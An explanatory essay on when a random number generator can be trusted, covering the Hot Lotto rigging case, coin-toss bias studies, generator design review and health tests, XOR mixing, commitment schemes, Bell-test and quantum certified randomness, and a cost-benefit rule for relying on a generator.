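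### Hot Lotto: a generator that cheated on certain days

In the Hot Lotto case, an insider deliberately made the output predictable, but only occasionally. Eddie Tipton was the security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association and wrote the software for the computers it supplied to several US states to draw winning numbers. A Hot Lotto ticket bought in Des Moines, Iowa, on 23 December 2010 won a $16.5 million jackpot that the lottery never paid out. The Gazette reports that the scheme unravelled after investigators found that Tipton had bought the ticket. In 2017 he agreed to plead guilty in Iowa and Wisconsin, and the Associated Press' *The Latest* (2017) reports that he admitted rigging jackpots in multiple states.

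Midpage (2017), in a summary of an Iowa Supreme Court ruling, notes that the older drawing machines in that case had been wiped. Wisconsin had kept its machines in locked storage, so the best description of the method comes from the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016). An altered file replaced the normal random routine with a predictable one when three conditions held:

- it was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year
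- the time was after 8 p.m.
- the day was a Wednesday or a Saturday.

The altered routine calculated its seeds from facts such as the machine's name and the range of numbers in the game, so Tipton could narrow the result down to a short list in advance. He gave his friend Robert Rhodes index cards with several sets of numbers to play in Wisconsin's Megabucks draw on 29 December 2007, and one of the sets won Rhodes about $783,000 after tax. Three years later Tipton gave him more cards. Rhodes had second thoughts and played only some of the sets, and the winning numbers were on a card he had left out.

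From the first rigged Megabucks draw in December 2007 to the last in December 2010, only four of about 314 draws met the conditions, so testing the numbers from all the draws would have been hopeless. The winning numbers on the first rigged date, 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49, look no different from those of an honest draw. A tester could have run millions of practice draws on an ordinary day and seen only the output of the normal routine.

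A better test would have been to set the machine's clock to a future draw date, run the draw, reset everything and run it again. There are about 14 million ways to choose six numbers from 49, so a fair machine would almost never repeat a result. The consultant who examined the seized machines similarly recreated the conditions of the four draws and got the exact winning numbers each time. But he already had the altered file and knew which dates to try. Someone testing beforehand would have had to suspect a date trigger and check a whole year of evenings.

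Predictability that leaves no trace in the output may still show up in who makes money from it, and in Tipton's case the list of winners was more revealing than the numbers. Kiowa County Press' *Guilty Plea for Stealing Millions from Multi-State Lottery* describes how Iowa's case led Colorado officials back to a 2005 draw, where one of the winning tickets had come from Tipton's brother. One big win proves little, because somebody has to win most jackpots, but several wins by the friends and relatives of the man who wrote the software are hard to explain by luck.

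### Coins and the side they start on

A tossed coin can also look fair in the record while being slightly predictable to someone who sees which side starts facing up. Until recently, the large coin-tossing experiments recorded only heads and tails. Karl Pearson's 24,000 tosses and John Kerrich's 10,000 cannot show whether a coin tends to land on the side it started from, because neither man wrote down the starting side.

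Bartoš and colleagues collected 350,757 coin tosses. Five students made 75,036 of them for their theses, another 35 people made 203,440 at marathons lasting up to 12 hours, and volunteers recruited online made the rest. They used 44 types of coin and tossed in sequences of about 100. The starting side was random for the first toss of a sequence, and each later toss started with the side that had just landed facing up. People caught the coin in their hand, repeated any toss they dropped, and filmed themselves.

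The same tosses gave very different results for the two questions.

| Result | Expected if fair | Observed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 175,378.5 | 175,421 | 0.14 |
| Same side as it started | 175,378.5 | 178,079 | 9.1 |

A tester who counted heads would have found an almost perfectly even split, with a p-value of about 0.89. Counting how often the coin landed on the side it started on would have led the tester to reject fairness under any usual standard. The tossers knew which hypothesis they were testing, so some could have influenced the results, but Bartoš and colleagues think this is unlikely and found nothing suspicious when they checked the videos. Without the four people who had the strongest same-side bias, the excess of same-side landings is still about seven standard deviations.

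Each result was slightly more likely to repeat the previous one, so a runs test would also have detected the bias. An earlier experiment at Berkeley shows how a different procedure can hide the cause. Janet Larwood started every toss heads up and got 10,231 heads in 20,000 tosses, 3.3 standard deviations more than expected from a fair coin. From the results alone, her coin would seem to favour heads. Priscilla Ku started every toss tails up and got 10,014 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin.

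If someone secretly chooses the starting side at random before each toss, the coin's bias toward landing on that side disappears from the record of heads and tails. But a spectator who sees the starting side can still predict about 50.8% of tosses correctly. If the tester also had a list of the starting sides, about 38,000 tosses would typically be enough to detect the bias at three standard deviations.

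This advantage is small but worth having. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that someone who knows the starting side and makes 1,000 one-dollar bets on coin tosses at even money would win $19 on average. On comparable bets, a casino would make about $5 at blackjack against a player using perfect strategy, and $27 at single-zero roulette. The researchers recommend concealing the starting side when a lot depends on the toss.

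## What can justify relying on a generator if its output cannot?

The people who found the faults in the previous section mostly did so by examining the generator itself. Shumow and Ferguson studied the Dual EC specification, and the consultant in Wisconsin had Tipton's altered file. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (Kulikov, Storz and colleagues, 2024) concludes more generally that certifying randomness always involves certifying the process that generates it. Other methods let people use a generator safely without knowing what is inside it.

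### Reading the design

A reviewer of a pseudorandom generator wants to know what an attacker would have to do to predict it. According to Saarinen, the usual goal is a mathematical proof that anyone who can break the generator can also break a well-studied algorithm such as AES. The reviewer also has to check where the seed comes from and who chose the constants.

A poor choice of constants can make a generator predictable even without a trapdoor. One of the reference generators in NIST's test manual repeatedly raises a fixed number g to a power and divides by a 512-bit prime, and the remainder becomes the next block of output. The manual doesn't give the number of different remainders that the powers of g can leave. Saarinen calculated that there are about 10⁴⁸, which is reassuringly many. But he also found a number whose powers leave only 11, and his calculation implies that other numbers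 would leave about 176 million. If the generator used one of those, an attacker could list every possible block, but the output would probably still pass the suite, because a million bits contain only 1,953 blocks and the chance that any two of them will match is only about 1%.

A review can also raise a suspicion that nobody can settle. Saarinen gives the example of the Micali–Schnorr generator in a 2011 international standard. The generator's default constants are each the product of two large primes, but the standard gives only the products. Anyone who kept the primes could probably work out the generator's internal state, and a reviewer can't tell whether anyone kept them.

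A good design helps only if the program follows it. *Bridging the Gap between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2024) describes how NIST checks this. A laboratory supplies the inputs, the seller returns the generator's outputs, and NIST's validation programme compares them with the correct answers. Many devices run a similar known-answer check whenever they start up. These checks rule out most programming errors in the algorithm, but not a secret copy of the seed or a trigger like Tipton's that changes the program on certain dates. If a check supplies its own seed, it also can't show whether the generator will get a good seed in normal use.

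### Modelling the noise

For a physical generator, the nearest thing to a security proof is a *stochastic model*, a mathematical description of how the noise arises and what probabilities it can produce. Barker and colleagues say that a trustworthy entropy estimate requires knowledge of the physical process, and that statistical methods applied from outside are only a sanity check. Germany's evaluation guidelines, AIS 20/31, require a stochastic model for every physical source, while NIST's SP 800-90B only suggests one.

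Suppose an engineer can show that a circuit's bits are independent and that each is 1 with a probability between 45% and 55%. The best guess of a bit is then right at most 55% of the time, so each bit has at least 0.86 bits of min-entropy, and a 128-bit key needs at least 149 raw bits. The engineer still has to turn the raw bits into fair ones. John von Neumann's method takes them in pairs, outputs 0 for 01 and 1 for 10, and discards 00 and 11. If every raw bit is 1 with the same probability p, then 01 and 10 each have probability p(1 − p), so the output is exactly fair.

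This only works if the model is right. The alternating box's output splits into the pairs 01, 01, 01 and so on, which von Neumann's method turns into an endless string of zeros.

The choice of entropy measure also matters. Suppose a faulty source prints 128 zeros half the time and 128 fair bits the other half. Its *Shannon entropy*, a kind of average, is about 65 bits. Its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because a thief who guesses all zeros is right half the time. NIST's series uses min-entropy, while AIS 20/31 also allows Shannon entropy for most classes of generator under suitable conditions.

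Circuits age and fail, so both sets of standards require *health tests* while the generator is running. NIST defines two continuous tests. The first raises an alarm if the source gives the same value too many times in a row, and the second if one value becomes too common in a stretch of output. If the first test is set to raise an alarm at 41 identical bits in a row, a fair source will cause a false alarm about once in 2.2 trillion bits, whereas a stuck source will trigger it almost at once.

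The alternating box would pass both tests forever. AIS 31, the German guideline for physical generators, requires developers to choose tests that fit their model of the source, rather than from an approved list, and to give evidence that the tests work. A developer whose circuit might start to oscillate would have to test for oscillation.

The standards also try to limit the damage if someone steals a generator's internal state. In AIS 20/31's class DRG.4, a pseudorandom generator must take in fresh randomness after every 2¹⁷ bits of output, enough to give its state at least 240 bits of min-entropy. A thief who copied the state once could therefore predict only about 131,000 bits. According to Schindler's *New AIS 20/31 with a focus on cryptographic postprocessing*, the 2024 version lets developers in the strictest class claim a min-entropy between 0.98 and almost exactly 1 per output bit.

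Buyers will rarely check any of this themselves. In Germany, the developer sends prototypes and documents to an accredited laboratory, and the Federal Office for Information Security reviews the laboratory's report. NIST's programme also uses laboratories, but the seller produces the data they analyse, which consist of at least a million samples plus more from repeated restarts. A certificate is therefore good evidence about a design but weaker evidence about the device a buyer receives. A dishonest seller could send the laboratory data from a better device, and someone could alter the buyer's device after it left the factory. *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on guidance from the standards body ETSI that covers tampering as well as testing.

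### Mixing in an independent bit

A buyer who can't open the box can protect herself by combining its output with bits of her own. The operation is XOR, which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Let the box's bit be 1 with some unknown probability p, and let the buyer's bit be fair and independent of it. The result is 1 if the box gives 0 and the buyer 1, or the other way round, so its probability of being 1 is

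(1 − p) × ½ + p × ½ = ½,

whatever p is.

The result is fair even to someone who knows what the box will print. Suppose the seller has the tape and knows that the next n bits will be the string x. The mixture equals a given string z exactly when the buyer's own bits are x XOR z, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Every mixture is equally likely, so the seller can do no better than guess.

The proof also works with the two sources swapped, so a fair box protects a buyer whose own source is bad. Mixing helps even if neither source is fair, as long as they are independent. For example, two sources that each give 1 with probability 60% combine into one that gives 1 with probability 48%.

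The buyer's bits and the box's bits must be independent. If the seller can see the buyer's bits before the box prints, he can make the box print the same bits, and the mixture will be all zeros. Mixing the output of two copies of one pseudorandom generator with the same seed also gives all zeros.

Someone with a perfectly fair source of her own would not need the box, but most people's own sources are slow and slightly flawed. Suppose the buyer tosses a coin 128 times and mixes the results into a 128-bit key. Suppose also that the seller has the tape and saw which side started up on every toss. If the coin lands on its starting side 50.8% of the time, the key still has about 125 bits of min-entropy. The most biased tosser in Bartoš and colleagues' study got the starting side 60% of the time. At that rate the key would have about 94 bits, still far too many for the seller to guess. If the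 buyer needs millions of bits, she can use the key as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, but she must then assume that nobody can break the generator.

### Committing before play

Suppose a casino and a player want to toss coins over the internet by combining a number from each of them. Whoever sends a number second can choose the result. They can prevent this with a *commitment*:

1. The casino picks a secret seed and publishes its *hash*, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the seed but hard to reverse.
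2. The player sends a seed of her own.
3. The casino computes the tosses from both seeds, and they play.
4. The casino reveals its seed, and the player checks that it matches the hash and gives the same tosses.

After the first step, the casino can't switch to another seed unless it finds one with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a good hash function. The player can't work out the casino's seed from the hash, provided the seed is long and random. If the seed were a single bit, she could hash 0 and 1 and see which one matched.

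Without the second step, the commitment would show only that the casino had not changed its seed. The casino could still have tried about a million seeds beforehand and picked one that made it win the first 20 tosses.

The casino can also cheat by refusing to reveal its seed. If the two sides then start again, a casino that refuses once, after a losing toss, will win 75% of the time. The rules should therefore count a refusal as a loss. The player then has to trust only her own seed and the hash function. But the scheme can't be used to make secret keys, because both sides end up knowing the result.

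### Two boxes that can't confer

With two boxes instead of one, the buyer can set a test that no prewritten tape can reliably pass. She puts the boxes far apart and, in each round of a game, sends each one a random bit as a question. Each box replies with a bit. The boxes win the round if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, in which case their answers must differ.

Suppose tapes fix the answers in advance. The first box will answer a₀ to question 0 and a₁ to question 1, and the second will answer b₀ or b₁. To win every time, they need

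a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

The three equations make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last condition. Any pair of tapes therefore loses on at least one of the four combinations of questions, and wins at most 75% of rounds on average.

Quantum mechanics allows a higher score. If the boxes share pairs of entangled particles, and the question each box receives determines how it measures its particle, they can win about 85.4% of rounds. The 75% limit is a form of *Bell's inequality*, named after the physicist John Bell, and an experiment that checks whether real devices exceed that limit is a *Bell test*.

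Kulikov and colleagues' devices won the equivalent of 78.4% of rounds in this game. On average, devices win at most 75% of rounds when their answers are fixed beforehand and at most 85.4% when the rounds are quantum, so the answers weren't fixed beforehand in at least 32% of the rounds. This would hold even if a dishonest seller had built both devices. A single box can't provide such evidence, because a tape can reproduce anything one box prints. With two boxes, whoever writes the tapes has to prepare for questions they haven't seen.

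The answers are only partly unpredictable, so researchers use a program called an *extractor* to condense them into a shorter string that is almost perfectly fair. *Experimentally Generated Random Numbers Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signaling* (2017) reported 256 such bits, and *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018) reported 1,024 with a much smaller error. The public beacon in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* now does this routinely. In its first 40 days, it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, and each success produced 512 published bits with an error bound of 2⁻⁶⁴. Most of the failures came from software errors.

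The beacon's certificate depends on four assumptions:

- no signal travels faster than light
- the questions are independent of the devices
- the measured times and distances are accurate
- the recording equipment is honest and secure.

If one box's question could reach the other box before it answered, the two could win every round. The beacon's stations are 110 metres apart, and its devices answer within about 260 nanoseconds, too soon for a signal to arrive from the other station, since light takes about 370 nanoseconds to cross that distance.

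The last assumption is a problem for anyone who only receives the data, since someone could have faked both the questions and the answers on one computer. The beacon's operators therefore split the work. NIST runs the Bell test, the University of Colorado analyses the data, and an outside service supplies the random seed for the extractor. They publish hashes as they go, and they commit to the data before anyone can know the seed, so no single party can control the result or quietly change the record. The beacon's output is public, so it suits lotteries and audits but not secret keys.

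### Who chooses the questions?

The assumption about the questions is the most important of the four. If the seller knew them all in advance, he could write tapes that won every round. Even if he could guess each question correctly only 53.5% of the time, he could write tapes that lost only on the combination of questions he thought least likely. That combination would come up in about 21.6% of rounds, so the tapes would match Kulikov and colleagues' score of 78.4%.

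The buyer therefore seems to need random bits to make random bits. Many experiments only *expand* randomness, turning some good random bits into more. Kulikov and colleagues set out to *amplify* it, turning imperfect bits into nearly perfect ones. Their two superconducting devices, 30 metres apart, completed 1.34 billion rounds in about nine hours. The preprint reports 20,431,465 final bits, with an error bound of one in a trillion. The result holds even if an attacker could guess each question correctly up to 50.75% of the time, whatever the attacker knew about earlier ones. The devices that chose the questions have an excess predictability below 0.001%, according to their manufacturer.

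No experiment can do without the assumption completely. According to a view called *superdeterminism*, a common cause fixed both the questions and the answers long ago. If so, the tapes could win any game, and no data could reveal it.

### A quantum computer against the clock

A customer who uses a quantum computer over the internet can't check how far apart its parts are. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, relied on a time limit instead. They sent a 56-qubit machine random *circuits* (lists of quantum operations) and asked for one output string from each. Every circuit makes some strings more likely than others, but an ordinary computer needs a very long calculation to find which. Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer at the time, would have taken about 100 seconds per circuit, while the quantum computer took 2.15 seconds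 on average.

The researchers later used supercomputers to check 1,522 of the 30,010 answers. A perfect quantum computer would score about 1 on their test and a blind guesser about 0. The machine scored 0.32, just above the required 0.3. They concluded that the answers contained at least 71,313 bits of entropy, about 4% of the bits the machine returned. This conclusion assumes that an attacker can only run each circuit honestly on a quantum computer or simulate it by the best known method with limited computing power.

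A follow-up, *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (Liu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025), gave attackers much less time. The team used 64 qubits of a newer machine and held back the final measurement instructions until the rest of the circuit had run. The answers then arrived within 30 milliseconds on average, too soon for an attacker more than 4,500 km away to send a signal and get a reply. The score rose to 0.586. The team could amplify a source with as little as 0.41 bits of min-entropy per bit, far worse than Kulikov and colleagues' method can tolerate. However, they had to assume that the attacker had no more than five times the power of the Aurora supercomputer. This only has to be true during the experiment, so faster computers built later would not expose the bits.

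In *Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* (2026), Coladangelo, Khurana and colleagues proved that one device can certify its own randomness without a time limit, in a way that anyone can check quickly. The device searches a large set of strings for one whose parts all hash to 0. Unless it consults the hash function an enormous number of times, it can succeed only by a method that makes the answer partly random. The proof treats the hash function as a perfectly random table, which no real hash function is. An earlier version of the protocol relied on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the startup Physical Superintelligence has since proved, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

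### How sure is sure enough?

Most buyers will never run a Bell test, and will have to decide about the box while they still have doubts. Suppose relying on it gains G if it is sound and loses L if someone can predict it, while not using it gains and loses nothing. For a buyer whose credence that the box is sound is c, the expected gain from relying on it is

cG − (1 − c)L.

This is positive only if c is greater than L/(G + L).

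For a scientist who would gain $1,000 from a successful simulation and lose $1,000 if the generator spoiled it, G and L are equal, so the threshold is 50%. Nobody is trying to predict the scientist's numbers, so "sound" means only that they have no pattern that affects the calculation. For a lottery that would save $1,000 by using the generator but lose $999,000 if an insider predicted a draw, L is 999 times G, so the threshold is 99.9%.

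The buyer in the section on test suites ended up 71% sure that the box was fair and 29% sure that the seller had kept the seed of a good pseudorandom generator. Either kind of box would do for the simulation, so the scientist can go ahead. The lottery requires odds of 999 to 1 that the box is fair, and the buyer's odds are only about 5 to 2. Reaching 999 to 1 would take evidence that is about 400 times more probable if the box is fair than if the seller kept the seed. More output can't provide that, but evidence about the mechanism might.

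As a third option, the lottery's staff could spend $10 to roll dice in front of witnesses and mix the results into the draw. If the dice are fair and independent of the box, the draw is sound whatever the box does, and the lottery gains $990. Dice can't supply enough numbers for a simulation, but the scientist could mix in a second, unrelated generator. The table assumes that this also costs $10 and works.

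| Credence that the box is sound | Simulation, box alone | Lottery, box alone | Either, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −$200 | −$599,000 | $990 |
| 70% | $400 | −$299,000 | $990 |
| 99.9% | $998 | $0 | $990 |
| 99.9999% | $1,000 | $999 | $990 |

Mixing at a cost of k is better than relying on the box alone if k is less than (1 − c)(G + L). The scientist should therefore mix unless the credence c is above 99.5%, and the lottery's operator should mix unless c is above 99.999%.

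The dice could be flawed too, but if they and the box fail independently, the draw is predictable only when both fail. A lottery that is 90% sure of the box then needs to be only a little over 99% sure of its dice, whereas it would need to be 99.9% sure of a single source. Mixing gives no protection if the same insider controls both, as Tipton might have done.

### Priors that the output can't correct

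A critic could object that the threshold is precise but the credence is not. Suppose one lottery manager starts out 99.99% sure that the seller kept no copy of the seed, and another is 50% sure. They can watch the box for years without coming closer to agreement, because its output is practically as probable if the seller kept a copy as if the seller didn't. The first manager would rely on the box alone and the second would not, and the rule gives them no way to tell who is right.

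The objection is correct about the output, but mixing makes the disagreement matter much less. Both managers are below 99.999%, so both should pay the $10 even if they still disagree about the seller. Similarly, a player who adds her own seed to the casino's doesn't need an opinion about how the casino chose its seed.

The managers still have to believe that their dice are fair and that the seller can't predict the rolls, just as the beacon's users have to believe that the questions were independent of the devices. The output can't confirm these beliefs either, but they are easier to defend than a belief in a stranger's honesty. A dishonest seller can predict the box's bits by keeping a copy of the seed, but to predict the mixture he would also have to predict the rolls of dice that the lottery bought elsewhere and rolled after the box had printed its bits.
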